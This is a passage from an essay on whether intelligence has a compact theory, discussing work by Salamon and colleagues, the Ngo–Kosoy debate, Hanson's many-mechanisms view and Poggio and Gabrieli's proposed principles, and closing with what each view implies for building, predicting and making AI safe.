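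Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, but many of these versions are as unpredictable as the originals. Rule 110 was the only rule they knew to be provably irreducible, and the predictable version they found for it is trivial. It tracks a sequence of five cells that the rule never produces, so it always predicts that the sequence will be absent. Still, their results show that an irreducible system can have some predictable large-scale behaviour, though whether that includes any behaviour people care about depends on the system.

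Natural selection is a large-scale theory. It explains a swift's wings without tracking individual atoms, and would do so even if the exact history of life could be worked out only by simulating every step. A compact theory of intelligence could similarly explain how minds learn and plan without predicting anyone's next thought.

### Evidence from animals

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) asks whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or are necessarily a collection of special cases. The word "efficient" excludes AIXI, which is easy to state but impossible to run. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* excludes AIXI for a different reason. It calls general intelligence compact only if something can solve a wide range of real problems without being a bundle of many narrow problem-solvers, and AIXI is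 in effect a bundle of every possible program.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, favoured simple principles. He joked that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the project coming last. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, by contrast, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of tools that each evolved for a different problem.

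Salamon and colleagues looked for evidence in how easily evolution made animals more intelligent. If intelligence rests on general principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the existing brain structures, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of the same design. But if intelligence is a list of special tricks, each improvement needs a new trick, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half.

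Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, which Salamon and colleagues count as evidence for general principles of intelligence. But a brain made of a thousand separate tools could produce the same correlation. If each tool worked better with more neurons, a mutation that enlarged the whole brain would improve all of them at once. The correlation shows that existing brain structures benefit from extra size, but not how many kinds of structure there are.

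Their other evidence from animals is that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses, crows, elephants and other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom later used this to argue that evolving complex learning doesn't take extraordinary luck. The same fact is weaker evidence that complex learning is easy to explain, since selection might assemble a different set of tricks in each lineage.

Human strengths and weaknesses are mixed evidence on whether intelligence has a compact theory. People see and navigate very well but struggle to do long sums in their heads, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. They can also use old abilities for new purposes, for example by picturing an abstract problem as a diagram. Salamon and colleagues infer that many different sets of specific abilities can approximate general intelligence. They think the evidence from human culture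 is similarly mixed. The scientific method is a simple idea that made whole communities more capable, but so did potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals, which are separate inventions.

They concluded that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligible methods, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary. They thought the answer mattered for forecasting. If intelligence is intelligible, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people might understand it well enough to show that it is safe. If not, progress should be gradual and rely on black boxes that nobody can prove much about.

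Progress since 2010 doesn't fit either forecast neatly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a simple idea from 2017 that works for text, images and proteins. But much of the improvement since then has come from more hardware and data, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. The method is general and easy to state, but people understand the resulting networks poorly, and neither forecast includes that combination.

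### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't calculate it from an animal's basic traits with a simple formula. Long legs help a wolf on open ground and may hinder it in thick forest, so the formula would have to describe the whole animal and its surroundings.

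Ngo thought that many people working on AI safety treated intelligence like momentum, an attitude he called realism about rationality. He suspected intelligence was more like fitness. Intelligence in people, animals and neural networks is messy, and so are the concepts people reason with. He granted that human intelligence copes with problems it didn't evolve for, which suggests something general. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and that doesn't give biologists an equation for fitness.

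The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of safe AI, replied that fitness is easy to define as the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely use mathematical models of evolution. Ngo answered that he could define intelligence just as easily, as expected performance on a broad set of tasks, which is roughly how Legg and Hutter defined it. But he wanted a model of how intelligence works, and such a definition only gives a way to measure it.

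Kosoy's main argument was that Ngo was asking for a theory of one arbitrary mind, the human brain, whereas a theory of intelligence would describe the space of possible minds. The brain is full of evolutionary accidents and adaptations to its particular hardware. A theory of evolution similarly describes how populations can change without listing the organs of a wolf. Nor does anyone expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those that have ever existed on any planet. The physics of planets can still be fairly simple, and we can use it to work out which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely.

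This is a good answer to the objection that brains are messy, but it doesn't show that the space of minds has simple laws. Kosoy argued for that separately. She wrote that rationality is how we find the laws of physics, so it is in a sense more fundamental than physics and should be at least as simple. Ngo replied that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complex than the game. His example is enough to show that Kosoy's conclusion doesn't follow, since a tool for finding simple things can itself be complicated.

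He also pointed out that most human reasoning isn't like a mathematical proof. People link vague concepts and notice patterns, and nobody knows how to formalise this. Kosoy answered that a machine can learn by a method its designers fully understand, even if the machine contains no description of that method. So people's inability to state the rules they think by is little evidence that no such rules exist.

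### Better algorithms can be more complicated

Another participant in the discussion said that Ngo's essay had changed his mind. His example was multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n^3 steps, a cleverer one takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. For tables with a thousand rows, that is about a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps, ignoring constant factors. If better methods are generally more complicated, an efficient mind might have no short explanation even if the problems it solves are easy to state.

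Kosoy thought that either some understandable method is as good as any other, apart from negligible differences, or there is an endless series of better and more complicated methods that become ever harder to find. She expected people to be able to prove which is true, so they would understand the problem either way. The second possibility would mean a long wait for human-level AI, since evolution used an enormous amount of computation in its search. The simple n^3 method is good enough for most practical purposes, and a simple method for intelligence might be too.

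The other participant replied that a method can be easy to find but long and hard to prove anything about. Machine learning regularly produces such methods, and evolution did too. This fits the results on short training code, where a few thousand lines can produce a network with billions of parameters. Kosoy said neural networks are mysterious because the field is young. She noted that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics.

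Her examples support the existence of theories that people haven't yet found. We can't use them to estimate how often people eventually find such a theory, because people remember the cases where one was found. Her second possibility also considerably weakens the theory claim. A proof that good methods get endlessly more complicated would explain why intelligence is hard to build, but it wouldn't provide a small set of principles for building it.

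### Better birds

Ngo and Kosoy agreed that an abstract theory of evolution is possible, but disagreed about how useful it would be. Ngo wrote that it can show that species adapt to new environments faster if they reproduce sexually, but it won't help anyone build a better bird. An abstract theory of intelligence might likewise show that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, which is true but doesn't help make a particular agent safe.

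Kosoy replied that mathematical models of evolution help people build better evolutions, and that building better birds requires models of birds, which are much messier. She also thought birds were a misleading example, because improving a bird means modifying an old, complicated and badly designed system. Making something vaguely like a bird from scratch would require a theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves.

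Kosoy preferred the example of cars. Engineers use mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics to design a car, and trial and error alone would work much less well. If a design explodes once in ten million journeys, a company that tests it on a thousand journeys will almost certainly see no explosions, but some will happen once millions of people drive the car. A theory of fuel and pressure can reveal the danger beforehand. Kosoy added that a spaceship is far more complicated than a car and needs at least as much theory, so simplicity is not the reason cars need it.

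Her other example was cryptography, which in the 1960s would have looked like a messy craft for which theory was nearly useless. The main theory was Claude Shannon's, which ignored how much computing power an attacker has. Today cryptographers can show that breaking many different systems would require solving one of a few mathematical problems that everyone believes to be hard. They still can't prove that those problems are hard, but they have far more reason to trust the systems than if they had only tried to break each one and failed.

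In *Irreducible Detail*, the economist Robin Hanson also uses cryptography as an example, but for the opposite conclusion. He observes that there seems to be no general way to break codes, and that codebreakers have to know many facts about particular codes. Both examples are fair, because codemakers can choose a design that suits the theory and codebreakers have to deal with whatever design was chosen.

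An intelligent animal is in some ways like the codebreaker, since it can't choose which world it has to understand. An engineer who wants a safe machine is more like the maker and can reject designs that nobody can analyse. Cryptography therefore gives some support to a theory of safe design, but much less to the hope that a few principles will explain animals' abilities. However, the designs that people can analyse may be much less capable than the ones they can't, and a company that wants the most capable machine may not be willing to limit itself to them.

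Ngo later wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to the view he had criticised. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. When asked whether he had explained the change, he linked to a piece he called the closest thing he had to an explanation. Without a fuller account of his reasons, his change of mind is only slight evidence for that view, and the discussion had already moved at least one reader in the other direction.

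### The case for many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, held that the mind is a large society of simple and very different processes. Neural Networks and Deep Learning quotes his summary from *The Society of Mind*: "The trick is that there is no trick." He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which take part in clearly different mental activities. Evolutionary psychologists add that all human cultures share some quite specific behaviour, such as music, dance, pronouns and swearing, which suggests that evolution built many specialised abilities into the brain.

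Nielsen finds this argument interesting but unconvincing. He replies that just as one law of gravity explains comets, planets and tides, common principles of growth and learning might produce different brain regions by acting on different inputs. The rewired ferrets show that this can happen in at least one case. Nielsen admits that he is defending only the possibility of common principles. Nobody has yet produced a single law that explains the different brain regions.

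Hanson's argument for many mechanisms draws on a wider range of examples. He argues that theories in thermodynamics, finance, cryptography, innovation and ecology leave many details unexplained and give reasons why no simple theory could predict them. If a simple formula predicted share prices, it would be worth so much that few people could have it for long. He adds intelligence to the list. He says human brains are clever mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none fully general, and use many of them for each task. Ordinary software improves in the same way. So there may be no powerful general theory that would revolutionise AI.

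Hanson's list is less discouraging than he suggests. Thermodynamics is a compact theory, and engineers can use it to calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine, though not to predict where each molecule will go. Ecologists also use natural selection, though they can't predict every species of beetle. If intelligence belongs on the list, it could have a compact theory even if most of the engineering depends on particular tricks. Hanson accepts that general theories explain what intelligence means and how it can generalise, but he disputes that a theory would supply most of the practical value.

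In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave a statistical reason to doubt that intelligence has a simple essence. He argued that most of the value of tools in industry, education and science comes from the many specific ones rather than the few most general. Even in mathematics, where people prize a handful of deep results, citations are spread among papers in much the same way as in other fields. He suspects that people expect a simple essence because they picture intelligence as someone like the mathematician John von Neumann. An excellent mathematician might seem to have five things that other people lack, whereas a successful firm plainly has thousands of small advantages.

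Citation counts are a doubtful measure here because they can miss the most general ideas, which everyone takes for granted. Few biologists, for example, cite Darwin when they use natural selection.

Hanson accepts what he takes to be the standard view of how people came to differ from chimpanzees, that the two brains have much the same architecture and a few modest improvements let people learn from one another. Knowledge then accumulated over generations, mostly as recipes, tools and words, which supports his claim that much of human ability consists of many small things. But learning from other people is a fairly general ability, and a theory of it could be compact even though what people learn is not.

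Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. The transformer is a reasonable candidate for the first, though a defender of Hanson could credit its usefulness to thousands of improvements in chips, data and training. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because he expected many small advances rather than a few large ones. That estimate looks much weaker after seven more years of progress, but many small advances would also produce fast progress if they came quickly.

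Another difficulty for a single theory is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing minds on one line from less to more intelligent. AI systems can be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, in combinations that no human shows. This weakens the comparison with momentum, which always has one definite value. It doesn't exclude a compact theory, which might explain why different designs have different strengths.

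### Proposed principles

Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, compare today's AI to the study of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful devices but had no theory of them. They say a theory of intelligence must fit the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. They think it should also cover artificial systems, because human and artificial intelligence are unlikely to work for entirely unrelated reasons. They propose two principles.

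The first, called sparse compositionality, is that the things worth learning are built from small parts, each of which depends on only a few others. Suppose an animal has to make a decision based on eight signals, each with ten possible values. A complete table would have 100 million entries. But if the decision can be made by combining the signals in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and then combining those, and each result also has ten possible values, seven tables of 100 entries each are enough. An animal or a network with several layers could plausibly learn those 700 entries.

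The second principle, genericity, is meant to explain why a simple method can find such a structure. Poggio and Gabrieli suppose that a learner gets useful hints early on about the things worth learning, so that a partly right answer is detectably better than a wrong one. They say this principle is more of a conjecture.

The odd-number rule, which Valiant's bacteria could not evolve, shows why the second principle is necessary. The rule has the structure that the first principle requires, because a cell could check the chemicals on the list one at a time and track only whether the count so far was odd or even. But a bacterium with a nearly right list gets no sign that it is close.

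According to Poggio and Gabrieli, anything a computer can calculate efficiently provably has the structure that the first principle describes. This makes the principle secure but not very informative, since it covers the bacteria's impossible rule as well as everything people can learn. The conjecture therefore has to explain most of the difference between what can be learned and what can't. If researchers could state it precisely and use it to predict which tasks a network will learn and how fast, they would have part of a compact theory.

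Both principles are also at least as much about the world and its tasks as about minds. Salamon and colleagues reached a similar idea from the no-free-lunch theorems. If one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have something in common that makes them understandable. Evolution offers some support for this, since selection could hardly have produced brains if partial solutions to the problems brains solve had brought no advantage.

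### Searching without knowing

Nielsen doubts that a very short program for AI exists, but he advises acting as though it does. People usually try to judge whether an idea is true, which he thinks can be a mistake when the idea is bold and the evidence is weak. He hopes the search for a short program will teach people enough to write a longer one that works.

Nielsen ends with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who was asked for his opinion during a 1980s debate over whether AI was imminent or impossible. Schwartz said that some of the developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen takes this to mean that AI depends on many simple, powerful ideas. That is a compromise between McCarthy and Minsky, because a hundred ideas are too many for one equation but few enough for a university to teach.

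His advice makes more sense for some researchers than for all of them. If a few hundred people look for simple principles and find none, the world loses little, and it gains a lot if they succeed. If everyone looked for simple principles, nobody would be collecting the particular tricks that Hanson thinks matter most. The advice also applies only to research. Someone deciding whether a machine is safe to release shouldn't act as though a theory of it exists.

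### Building, predicting and making safe

People want a theory of intelligence for at least three purposes, and evolution's example is not equally relevant to each.

Evolution shows that intelligent machines can be built without a theory of intelligence, since natural selection produced brains without one. Its success is therefore a reason to search for designs by trial and selection, given enough computing power. It gives less reason to expect that designers will need general principles, or find them. A theory could still save a lot of work, as thermodynamics did for engine builders, but the evidence for that comes from the history of engineering rather than from evolution.

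Others want to predict what intelligent systems will be able to do. The theory of evolution is an encouraging precedent, because it lets a doctor predict antibiotic resistance without knowing which mutation will cause it. A theory of learning might predict how much a network will improve with more data, even if nobody knows what any of its connections do. Such predictions are coarse, but people who plan for the effects of AI could use them.

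Making a machine safe requires knowing how that particular machine will behave, including in situations it has never encountered. Knowing the process that made a mind, and what that process rewarded, is not enough to know what the mind will want. Natural selection, for example, favoured leaving more offspring, but it produced people who use contraception. A biologist who understood selection perfectly but had never seen a human would have had little chance of predicting that.

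Kosoy's case for a theory of safety doesn't rely on evolution. She hopes first for exact definitions of "safe", then for learning methods that are provably safe but too slow to use, and eventually for practical methods whose safety depends on a few well-studied conjectures, as in cryptography. All of this requires designers to reject systems they can't analyse. Natural selection had no such restriction, so its success doesn't indicate how capable a machine built under one could be.
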